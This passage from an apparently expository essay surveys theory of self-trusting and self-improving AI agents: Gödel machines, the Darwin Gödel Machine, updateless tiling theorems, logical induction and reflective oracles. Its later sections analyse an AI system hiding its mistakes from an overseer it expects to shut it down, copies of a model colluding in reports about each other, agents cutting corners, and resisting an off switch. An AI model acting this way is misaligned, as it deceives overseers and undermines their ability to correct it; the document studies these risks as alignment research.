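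This obstacle doesn't rule out every rewrite. In one environment Schmidhuber describes, the best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly. The machine can prove that it should stop its lengthy preparations and start pressing, because the new program won't rely on further proofs. The obstacle affects rewrites that keep choosing actions by proof, which are the ones a self-improving agent most needs.

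Schmidhuber recognises that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, but doesn't think this should worry us, because people couldn't do much about such improvements either. This is not quite right, as people often adopt changes they have tested but not proved useful.

### Tests in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace the proofs with tests. They argue that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. A new tool may help a coding agent built on one language model, for example, and confuse an agent built on another. Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and some code that gives it tools. It then repeats these steps:

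1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents that score well and have produced few successors.
2. The agent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive and goes on to 50 more tasks, and the best agents take 200 in total.

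After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a test that uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The language model never changed, so these gains came from better tools and ways of working, such as making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

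Many of the improvements also worked in other settings. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. When Zhang and colleagues gave the best agent a newer language model, it solved 59.5 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, while the original agent solved 19 percent with the same model.

Giving up proofs helps because the system can keep changes that a rule accepting only immediate improvements would reject. Twice in the line leading to the best SWE-bench agent, a change lowered the score, but later versions built on it beat all their predecessors. The system also avoids the Löbian obstacle, because no agent has to approve its successor's reasoning. An outer program that the agents can't edit runs the tests and manages the archive.

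Testing, unlike proof, gives no guarantee about behaviour outside the tests. If an agent does something harmful in 1.5 percent of tasks, 200 tests have about a 5 percent chance of missing it. That estimate assumes the tests check for the harm, but SWE-bench measures only whether the agent solves the problem. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in their agents, which ran in sealed environments with time limits. They warn, however, that if the tests leave out properties such as safety, self-improvement could worsen misalignment over successive generations, which is the risk Yudkowsky wanted proofs to prevent.

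Later systems have mostly followed the empirical route. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is. This is closer to Schmidhuber's idea of valuing a change partly for the changes it makes possible. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets a language model rewrite its agent's logic, guided only by a high-level objective. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), this system and the newer Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the changes. Such systems have fewer fixed components to rely on than the Darwin Gödel Machine, so they again raise the question of whether to trust a successor's judgement.

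Proofs may become more practical now that language models can write them. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a programming system that can change its own rules, but only if each change comes with a proof that the proof checker Lean accepts. The proof must show that the change is a conservative extension, which roughly means that programs that already worked still give the same results. For example, the system allows a change that makes the previously meaningless expression (2 3 4) multiply its numbers to give 24. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because 1 + 2 would no longer be 3.

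A person, a language model or a search program can propose changes, and none of them has to be trustworthy. The rules for accepting changes can also change, if the new rules pass a check one level up. Lean's small core program, which does the checking, stays the same, so the system never has to prove that its own checker is reliable. But the guarantee covers only what programs compute. To prove that a new controller would keep a city's water drinkable, Amin's system would also need axioms about pumps, pipes and the people who use them, and the proof would be only as reliable as those axioms.

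## Agents that trust their later selves by expected value

An agent that acts on expected value can trust its successor if it expects that leaving the successor alone will turn out at least as well as changing it. It doesn't need a proof that the successor will always be safe. Suppose an agent running a waterworks expects its successor to keep the water drinkable on 99.9 percent of days. If it can't think of a change that would raise that figure, it has no reason to interfere.

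Löb's theorem does not stop this agent, because the theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, a point Demski and colleagues credit to Armstrong in 2013. The theorem's probabilistic counterpart would be that if an agent can prove "if I give P a probability of at least 90 percent, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be 0 = 1. An agent that can prove roughly what its own probabilities are can prove that it gives 0 = 1 far less than 90 percent. It can then prove the whole sentence, because an if-then sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false. But it can't prove 0 = 1, so the counterpart is wrong. An agent that relies on proofs can't show that the "if" part is false in the same way, because it can't prove that its theory T is consistent.

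This removes an obstacle to trust but doesn't give the agent a reason to trust its later self. A probabilistic agent can trust its later self too much, as the procrastination paradox showed. Armstrong did not prove that any such agent would leave its successors alone. In March 2025, Demski and colleagues published proofs of this kind, which they call mathematical sketches, for agents that follow updateless decision theory.

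### Updateless decision theory

Many agents would change how they decide if they had the chance. Suppose that Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. After heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent that reasons from what it has seen will refuse. The same agent would happily have rewired itself before the toss to make sure that it paid, so its way of deciding doesn't tile. (Omega's perfect prediction causes no contradiction here, because the agent never hears it in time to defy it.)

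Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells an agent to take the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation. The agent therefore pays the $10. Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time. When the agent observes o, it takes the action a that maximises

E(u | π\*(o) = a),

where π\* is the agent's own policy and the expectation uses the agent's prior, meaning its beliefs before it observed o. UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once, by maximising E(u | π\* = π) over every policy π.

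The two versions can disagree when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press either a red or a green button. We then erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is its second turn, and ask it to choose again. It knows from the start that it will get $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise.

UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies and picks green both times. UDT 1.0 considers each press separately, so its choice depends on what it expects to do on the other turn. If its prior gives a 20 percent chance of green on the other turn, whatever it does on this turn, pressing green is worth 0.2 × 10 = $2 and pressing red is worth 0.8 × 5 = $4. It presses red, reasons the same way on the second turn, and ends up with $5. This happens whenever it puts the chance of green below one third. If it puts the chance above one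 third, it presses green both times, so its expectation is self-fulfilling in either case.

If the agent could rewire itself on the first turn to press green on the second, pressing green and rewiring would be worth $10. UDT 1.0 therefore gives the agent a reason to modify itself in this example. The problem would disappear if we didn't tell the agent which turn it was on, because it would then make both presses in response to the same observation, so a single choice would determine both.

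### Choosing the whole policy

The tiling theorem for UDT 1.1 needs only one assumption, which Demski and colleagues call policy fairness. Under this assumption, the agent's expected utility depends on what it does and not on how it thinks. An agent may lose utility for walking east, for example, but not for running on a particular kind of chip. Any tiling theorem needs a similar assumption, because otherwise an agent could be punished just for staying as it is. But the assumption fails when an overseer reads an agent's internal reasoning and shuts it down for what she finds there, which gives the agent a reason to change how it thinks.

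The proof is short. Take any policy π that includes self-modification, such as "at noon, solder my circuits so that I turn left at the crossroads". There is another policy, eff(π), that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing: at noon the robot pretends to use the soldering iron, and at the crossroads it turns left. By policy fairness,

E(u | π\* = π) = E(u | π\* = eff(π)).

Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good alternative without self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. It may still be indifferent between the two, and the theorem doesn't determine which it then chooses.

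Demski and colleagues rightly find this result unsatisfying. A single calculation fixes the agent's response to every observation, so there is no later decision for it to trust. The agent has a complete self-model, a table of all its responses, which is accurate because the agent follows it. The diagonal argument causes no trouble, since the agent has no reason to defy its own plan. But the agent has to do all of its thinking in advance, and by the Vingean principle we can't expect that of a realistic agent.

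### Choosing one action at a time

An agent that follows UDT 1.0 has to trust its later self, because UDT 1.0 leaves later decisions open. In cases like the buttons, such an agent's decisions can interfere with each other, so a tiling theorem has to assume that they don't.

One version assumes this directly. Under policy coordination, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of its actions, taken alone, also looks at least as good as what the agent actually does. The button example violates this, because pressing green twice is the better policy but pressing green looks worse on each turn. Suppose an agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action. By policy fairness, a policy with the same outward behaviour but no self-modification is just as good overall. By policy coordination, that policy's action in this situation looks at least as good as the self-modifying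 one, which contradicts the strict preference.

Demski and colleagues object to their own theorem that the agent trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good. Their main theorem replaces policy coordination with assumptions about how the agent reasons:

| Assumption | What it means | Self-knowledge it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained fairness | Rewiring oneself to do something later is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire and then doing it | Little |
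| Limited self-modification | Each rewiring changes one other response and can't force a further rewiring | Little |
| Faith in joint argmax | "Whatever turns out to be the best choice" is worth at least as much as the best choice the agent could name | The value of a choice it hasn't made yet |
| Action coordination | The later choice that looks best alone is certain to be the one that goes best with the present choice | Certainty about how two of its own calculations will compare |
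| Knowledge of the decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, but needn't know what it will do | Its own rule |

For example, suppose that a delivery robot at its depot could rewire itself to take the ferry if it finds the bridge closed. The theorem shows that this is never better than the best option without rewiring:

1. By fine-grained fairness, rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire now and taking the ferry later. Limited self-modification ensures that nothing else changes.
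2. This is worth no more than the best pair of choices, one for the depot and one for the bridge, in which the robot doesn't rewire itself at the depot.
3. By faith in joint argmax, that pair is worth no more than making the best choice at the depot and then doing "whatever belongs to the best pair" at the bridge.
4. By action coordination, whatever belongs to the best pair is also whatever looks best at the bridge on its own.
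5. By knowledge of the decision procedure, the robot already expects to do whatever looks best at the bridge. It can therefore drop this condition, which leaves the value of the best choice at the depot without rewiring.

The theorem respects the Vingean principle in form, because the robot never has to know whether it will take the ferry. But step 3 brings back much of the self-knowledge that the principle was meant to exclude. Suppose the robot separately values the ferry at 70 and a detour by road at 60, but hasn't compared them and thinks either is equally likely to rank higher. If the result of the comparison tells it nothing about the routes themselves, it values "whichever ranks higher" at only 65. Forcing itself to take the ferry then looks like a gain of 5, so it rewires itself to do that. Faith in joint argmax rules this out by requiring the robot to value "whichever ranks higher"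 at 70 or more.

Action coordination is also a demanding requirement, because it requires certainty. Knowing the decision procedure is a much weaker requirement, since an agent can know its own rule without having applied it. But in the proof, the agent forms expectations about its own expectations, and it can't always do this consistently with an ordinary probability distribution. Demski and colleagues mention a framework by Christiano and others that makes this possible, but no computer could run it. The same is true of reflective oracles, which the next section covers.

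The assumption that agents can modify themselves only in limited ways seems easier to relax. Demski and colleagues expect the theorem to hold even if agents can make much larger changes to themselves, but they think some limit will remain for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it never gets to see all the consequences.

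### Beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit

The robot would have less trouble with step 3 if it expected to learn something from its later thinking. Suppose the detour is really worth either 80 or 40, with equal probability, and the robot will work out which before it chooses. The detour is still worth 60 on average, but "whichever comes out on top" is now worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 70 = 75, which is more than the ferry is worth. To reason like this in general, an agent needs probabilities for the results of calculations it hasn't done.

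Standard probability theory doesn't let an agent be uncertain about mathematical truths. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offers a standard that a reasoner with limited computing power can meet.

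The reasoner's probabilities act as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30 percent means the reasoner will buy or sell a share for 30 cents. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover settles one statement after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is efficient if the number of steps needed to work out the trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

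This condition has many consequences, because any pattern the prices ignore lets some trader profit. If the price of a statement swung up and down forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so every price must eventually settle. If no efficient method can predict distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing collection of traders into one and limits how much each can lose. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. On day n the possible gain is at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, so the total over all days is less than $1. These prices are a fixed point, which exists because the rules require traders' purchases and sales to vary continuously with prices.

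The same requirement lets the reasoner handle questions about itself. Consider the statement "on day n, the price of this statement will be below 80 cents". A price of 95 cents would make it false and a price of 10 cents would make it true, much as a contrary program does the opposite of whatever a predictor predicts. A logical inductor's price for such statements approaches 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 it will fall on, and an efficient observer would judge the statement about 80 percent likely to be true.

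### Trust in beliefs the agent hasn't formed yet

A logical inductor's current probability is approximately the average of the probabilities it expects to have later, but this alone doesn't mean it trusts its later self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a reasoner that is 50 percent sure of something and expects to discover the truth, then become certain of the opposite. Its expected future probability is still 50 percent.

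Their self-trust theorem excludes this. Leaving out some technical detail, it states that

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where φ is a statement and ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to nothing over time". Suppose the reasoner thinks a conjecture is 30 percent likely. If it learned that it would later think the conjecture more than 95 percent likely, it would raise its probability to about 95 percent or more at once.

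This self-trust replaces the principle that Löb's theorem rules out, "if I prove φ, then φ is true". The reasoner expects at least about 95 percent of the statements it later considers 95 percent likely to be true, without claiming that all its later beliefs will be correct. It can trust these beliefs without computing them. The self-trust theorem covers trust on day n in the beliefs of day 2ⁿ, which for n = 30 is almost three million years away.

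The theorem has to allow for one exception. Let φ be the statement "I will later give this statement a probability below 0.5". If the reasoner learned that its later probability would be exactly 0.5, it would know that φ was false, and it would be right to disagree with its later self. The theorem therefore covers only cases where the reasoner learns its later probability approximately. If it learns that this probability will be extremely close to 0.5, but not on which side, it gives φ a probability of roughly 0.5. So a logical inductor trusts its later self in general, but it can still be more accurate than its later self on questions designed to make the later self wrong.

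A logical inductor can also learn to trust its axioms, T. If T is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor comes to expect by day n that no proof of length up to f(n) leads to a contradiction. It never becomes certain that T is consistent outright, which T cannot prove by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

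All these guarantees describe what happens eventually. The self-trust theorem guarantees nothing about day 30 in particular, and a logical inductor may make any finite number of bad mistakes first. We also can't calculate in advance how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for any statement and any threshold below 100 percent, a day after which the inductor would give the statement at least that probability if it were provable. We could then find out whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while also looking for a day after one of these deadlines on which the probability was still too low. One of the searches must succeed, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability of a statement without a proof never approaches 100 percent. But no program can decide provability in general, so no program can compute these deadlines.

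An agent that approves thousands of small, reversible changes to itself might tolerate some early mistakes, but one that gets a single chance to approve a permanent successor can't, because that decision may be one of the mistakes the theory permits. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as impractical. It also only forms beliefs, so it would need a decision theory before it could choose anything.

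UDT is an awkward fit for logical inductors because it relies on the agent's prior, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are more or less arbitrary. An agent would do badly if it honoured every commitment it would have made before it had learned to reason. Demski and colleagues want the agent to act on its later reasoning unless it has a good reason not to. They illustrate this with a version of Omega's game in which the coin has an unknown bias, every bias is equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after these particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads and pay if it is below 10/11. If Omega averages over every series of practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and treat the coin as fair. Nobody has yet shown how to make an agent treat its own reasoning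 the same way as these tosses.

The agent's belief states are also too large for it to assign them probabilities. It needs those probabilities to choose well across situations, because its situation now includes everything it believes. At any time, a logical inductor has assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements. A statement that lists all those probabilities is much longer than any statement in that set, so the agent has no probability for it. Emmy, the embedded agent who can't hold a complete model of herself, has the same difficulty.

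Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for these oversized statements, so that each day's change in prices becomes an ordinary Bayesian update on the new price list. But Demski and colleagues point out that an agent could satisfy the rules by being certain that its prices will never change, which is plainly wrong. In other work, Demski and Martín Soto combined UDT with logical induction, but the resulting decision theory was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

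Another attempt lets an agent's separate decisions communicate. Demski (2025), in *Communication & Trust Writing Notes*, traces the idea to a conversation with Garrabrant after a conference talk on the tiling theorems. In the example of the red and green buttons, the message "I pressed green" from the first turn would be enough to make green the obvious choice on the second. Demski's first informal proof was wrong, and several formal drafts also failed. The main theorem for UDT 1.0 still depends on faith in joint argmax. Logical induction offers a possible way to weaken this assumption but does not yet provide a replacement.

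### Trust in people

Demski and colleagues treat corrigibility as trust in the overseer. This covers several criteria from the shutdown problem together, since a system that blocks the off switch and one that provokes the overseer into pressing it are both trying to alter her choice. Whether this trust is desirable depends on how the system would alter her choice. We don't want it to deceive her, but we usually do want it to tell her about a fault she has missed, which also alters her choice.

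The existing theorems don't carry over to the case where a person at an off switch replaces the robot's later self at the bridge. Knowledge of the decision procedure would require the system to be certain that she will choose whatever maximises the system's own expected utility under its own prior. No real overseer fits this description, and a corrigible system has to accept her decision even when it thinks she is wrong. Faith in joint argmax would require the system to value her unknown choice at least as highly as the best choice it could name, which fails as soon as it thinks it knows better. Fully updated deference exposes the same weakness in the off-switch game.

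Logical induction doesn't fill the gap either, because its self-trust theorem covers only a reasoner's trust in its own later beliefs. Demski is currently studying when one learner with limited computing power should come to trust another, according to *Abram Demski*, his profile from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Answering this would require identifying what evidence could justify such trust when the two learners have different beliefs and goals.

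## Agents with a probabilistic model of themselves

A contrary program makes any definite prediction of its action false, and predicting probabilities instead doesn't always help. In the Covid-19 example, the government's reaction changed abruptly at a forecast probability of one half, so no forecast was right. A predictor can avoid this if the predicted party can only ask yes-or-no questions about the forecast instead of seeing it, and some of the answers are random.

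*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts from matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match and the second if they differ. Two deterministic programs playing this game can't both predict each other perfectly, for the same reason that Wolpert's two devices can't both be right. Game theorists avoid the problem by letting each player choose at random, with a 50 percent chance of heads, but they treat the players as separate from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues want the players to be ordinary programs inside the world, and the randomness to come from the device the programs reason with.

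### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Given a program M and a fraction p, it answers 1 (yes) or 0 (no) to the question "Does M output 1 with probability above p?" It follows these rules:

- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers 1.
- If the probability is below p, the oracle answers 0.
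- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Each answer is independent of the others, even when a program repeats a question.

Let M be a program that queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

1. If 1 − x is above one half, the oracle must always answer 1. Then x = 1 and 1 − x = 0, which is a contradiction.
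2. If 1 − x is below one half, the oracle must always answer 0. Then x = 0 and 1 − x = 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. So 1 − x is exactly one half. The oracle may then answer at random, and x = 1/2 is consistent.

If M's query uses a threshold of 0.3 instead, the same reasoning shows that M outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and the oracle returns 1 with probability 0.7. M still outputs the opposite of each answer, but this doesn't violate the oracle's rules, because neither answer is wrong when the probability equals the threshold.

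M could try to work out its own probability by querying whether it is above one half, then above a quarter or three quarters, and so on. Twenty queries would narrow it down to within about a millionth, but M can never be sure of the exact value, which prevents it from building a contradiction.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can follow these rules for all programs at once. Two infinite tables can describe the oracle and the programs. One gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question, and the other gives the probability that each program outputs 1. Each table determines the other, except that the oracle's entry for an exact tie can be anything from 0 to 1. A reflective oracle exists if some pair of tables is consistent, and an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that such a pair exists. The theorem applies to functions that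 allow a range of outputs for the same input. Random answers at a tie provide that range, filling in jumps like the one in the Covid-19 example.

The full definition also covers programs that may never halt. For example, if a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle must treat it as outputting 1 with some fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5.

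### Making choices with an oracle

An agent can use the oracle to compare two actions without simulating anything. Let u₀ and u₁ be the expected utilities of actions 0 and 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability is above one half. If action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, we can set u₀ = 1 and u₁ = 0.75. The probability is then 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20.

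Other agents in the same world can also choose this way, without running each other's code. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In matching pennies, both options are worth the same to each player, and the oracle's random answers make each player choose heads or tails with equal probability. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it.

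### When a universal predictor predicts itself

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, predicts with a version of Solomonoff induction. This method assigns a weight to every program that could have produced the data so far, with shorter programs getting more. Neither AIXI nor the method is computable, so the method's hypotheses include neither. An environment could therefore run the predictor and keep proving it wrong by outputting whichever bit it gives the lower probability.

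In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) give both the predictor and its hypotheses access to a reflective oracle. The predictor then learns to predict any environment that a program with the oracle can simulate. This includes the one designed to make its predictions wrong, where it settles on a probability of one half. The three authors note that someone could build such an environment for a real predictor, but that reflective oracles do not exist in the real world.

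A simpler approach would be to use ordinary Solomonoff induction to predict the agent's whole history, including its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the resulting agent joint AIXI. People had often assumed that it would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail. Solomonoff induction reliably learns only sequences that one of its hypotheses could generate, and joint AIXI's actions come from a process more powerful than any of those hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

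The test environment just repeats the agent's last action back to it. A person would notice this after a few rounds, but for some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will match the action. The probability it gives to the whole record of matches shrinks to zero. For example, if the predictor gave each match a 90 percent chance, it would give a record of 100 matches a probability of about 1 in 38,000. AIXI's usual predictor, which treats actions as inputs instead of data, keeps the probability of the whole record above a fixed positive number.

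Part of the trouble is that Solomonoff induction's probabilities add up to less than 1, because some of its hypotheses stop producing output. If it gives 0.6 to a match, 0.1 to a mismatch and 0.3 to no further output, we can rescale the first two to about 0.86 and 0.14 so they add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this correction the predictor learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. The question is still open for environments with randomness. No one knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that cause the failure either, so the result shows a gap in the guarantees more than a fault we should expect to see.

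### The grain of truth problem

Similar difficulties arise when several agents learn about one another. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if each starts by giving the others' actual strategies some positive probability, however small (the "grain of truth"). Because each player's actual strategy is a best response to that player's own beliefs, the players need a set of hypotheses that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

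Small sets of this kind are easy to find. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such set contains the strategies that cooperate until a chosen round, or until another player defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects the opponent to defect first in round 50 should defect in round 49, which is also a strategy in the set. Larger sets are harder to find. The best response to beliefs about all computable strategies is generally not computable, so it falls outside the set of computable strategies. The set of all strategies is too large for any prior to give each one a positive probability.

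In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues consider the set of all strategies that a program can carry out with the help of one shared reflective oracle. This set includes every computable strategy, a mixture that gives some weight to every strategy in the set, and a best response to that mixture. Players whose beliefs are given by such a mixture eventually come close to playing a Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game. They can do so even if they start out knowing neither the rules nor that other players exist, but they then need to explore by Thompson sampling. In Thompson sampling, a player repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true.

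Earlier results had suggested that no such solution existed. Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered matching pennies with tiny random changes to the payoffs. The two options are then almost never worth exactly the same, so rational players don't randomise. They must either fail to predict each other or fail to act on their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set of games doesn't allow such arbitrary changes. The oracle can also make the options exactly equal, because it has some freedom in how it treats programs that never halt. This answers the objection, but it suggests that the solution is delicate, since a real agent with rounded probabilities has nothing to keep its options exactly equal.

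### Approximating the oracle

Some reflective oracles are computable in the limit, meaning that an ordinary program can produce approximations that converge to the oracle's answer probabilities. The program works through a list of all possible questions. At stage k, it chooses answer probabilities for the first k questions in steps of 1/2ᵏ, then runs the programs those questions are about for k steps each to look for contradictions. If it finds none, it moves to stage k + 1. If every way of extending the earlier answers leads to a contradiction, it goes back and changes them.

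The program revises the answers for each stage only finitely many times, so every answer eventually settles. But nobody can tell whether an answer has settled yet, or how far it is from its final value. A safety team therefore could not use an approximation to certify anything, because the next stage might overturn it. The search is also too slow to be practical, since even ten questions allow about 10³⁰ combinations of probabilities.

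All the players must also use the same oracle, and many exist. For a program that loops forever, for example, an oracle may assign any probability to the output 1. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption that is hard to justify for people. They speculate that it may be more reasonable for members of one culture or for parts of a single mind. Nothing suggests that a person and an AI system would share an oracle. The assumption is easier to justify for an agent that only has to predict itself, because the agent can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment.

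### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans ahead by searching for the best action at every future step. With four actions available, there are already about a million ways to act over the next ten steps. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, propose an agent, Self-AIXI, that replaces this search with a prediction of its own behaviour. It keeps one set of beliefs about its environment, ξ, and another about its own policy, ζ. After a history h, it chooses the action a that maximises

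Q(h, a) = the expected reward from taking a now and then acting as ζ predicts.

The agent compares only its four immediate actions. It estimates that the action it picks is at least as good as what it expected itself to do, and it then updates its self-model, ζ, on that choice. Over time, the agent comes to predict its own improvements. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat a planning agent in three environments and matched it in two.

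Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, but their proof depends on two questionable assumptions. The first is that the set of policies Self-AIXI considers possible includes its own. They gave no example of such a set, but Wyeth and colleagues have since constructed one with a reflective oracle. The second is a technical condition on how good the agent's policy would be after actions it doesn't normally take. Wyeth (2025) objects in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that this condition essentially assumes the conclusion.

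Wyeth illustrates the problem with an agent that wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the island is worth 10, drowning −90 and staying put 0. If the agent thinks it would swim with probability s, jumping in is worth 10s − 90(1 − s) = 100s − 90. An agent that is 80 percent sure it would swim values jumping at −10 and stays where it is. It would have swum, since swimming is clearly better once it is in the water, but it never jumps and so never finds this out. Its belief about what it would do in the water stays wrong forever, even though its beliefs about what it actually does are accurate.

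As one remedy, *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes that Self-AIXI explore by occasionally taking a random action, and shows that it then becomes nearly optimal in the long run without the disputed assumptions. In the island example, random exploration would eventually make the agent jump in, but it could also make the agent sink.

We could instead build the agent to trust its plans, but some distrust is useful. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI assumes it will carry out its plans, so it would keep returning to those rooms, each time intending to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions could notice that it misbehaves on, say, three visits out of ten, and avoid them. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent almost certain it will keep choosing as usual ends up nearly optimal.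 An edit to the post marks the theorem as broken, because such an agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

### Embedded Bayesian agents

Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself are separate from its beliefs about the world. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two, so that their embedded Bayesian agents can treat their own actions as evidence about other agents. This matters most when the agents are similar. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with the payoffs used for FairBot (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 if only one defects). If the agent assigns probability m to its copy making the same choice, its expected payoff is 2m for cooperating and m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m for defecting. It therefore cooperates if m is above 0.75.

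This way of choosing is evidential decision theory, in which an agent takes the action that would be the best news about the world. An agent using causal decision theory considers only what its action causes, so it defects even against an exact copy. Because embedded Bayesian agents choose evidentially, they need not end up in a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, given a grain of truth, these agents approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is optimal given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are linked to those of others.

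Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a predictor that can supply such beliefs for a wide range of universes. Its hypotheses include every computable universe, as well as universes containing agents that use the predictor itself, so the grain of truth condition holds. Like Solomonoff induction, it favours simple hypotheses. A universe with two copies of one program takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated programs, so these agents start out inclined to believe that others resemble them.

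Evidential reasoning brings back the problem of the five- and ten-dollar bills, in which an agent certain of its choice couldn't evaluate the alternative. Wyeth, who studies a closely related agent, points out that its predictor gives every finite history a nonzero probability, so every action has a defined value. But when an agent has learned that it almost never takes an action, its estimate of that action's value may depend on strange hypotheses about why it would take it, and what happens then is an open question.

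### Accurate beliefs and bad outcomes

These results show that an agent and its overseer could in principle hold accurate beliefs about themselves and each other, even though each reacts to what the other is likely to do. However, more than one set of beliefs may be consistent. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above one half, then output the oracle's answer. It could output 1 always, never or half the time, depending on the reflective oracle.

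The same can happen between an AI system and its overseer. If the system expects her to fix the mistakes it admits, it may report them, and she then has good reason to respond that way. If it expects her to shut it down permanently, it may hide its mistakes, and an overseer who keeps discovering hidden mistakes has good reason to be harsh. In both cases, each side predicts the other correctly. Wyeth suggests that for agents with the same source code we would probably want a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle, but has not studied how to choose one. Cooperation between copies may be dangerous for an overseer, for example if she relies on one copy of a model to report on another.

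Accurate beliefs don't guarantee good behaviour even when there is only one equilibrium. Suppose an agent can work honestly or cut corners, and its overseer can check the work or not. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff, and the second is hers:

| | She checks | She doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works honestly | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent cuts corners | −9, −1 | 1, −20 |

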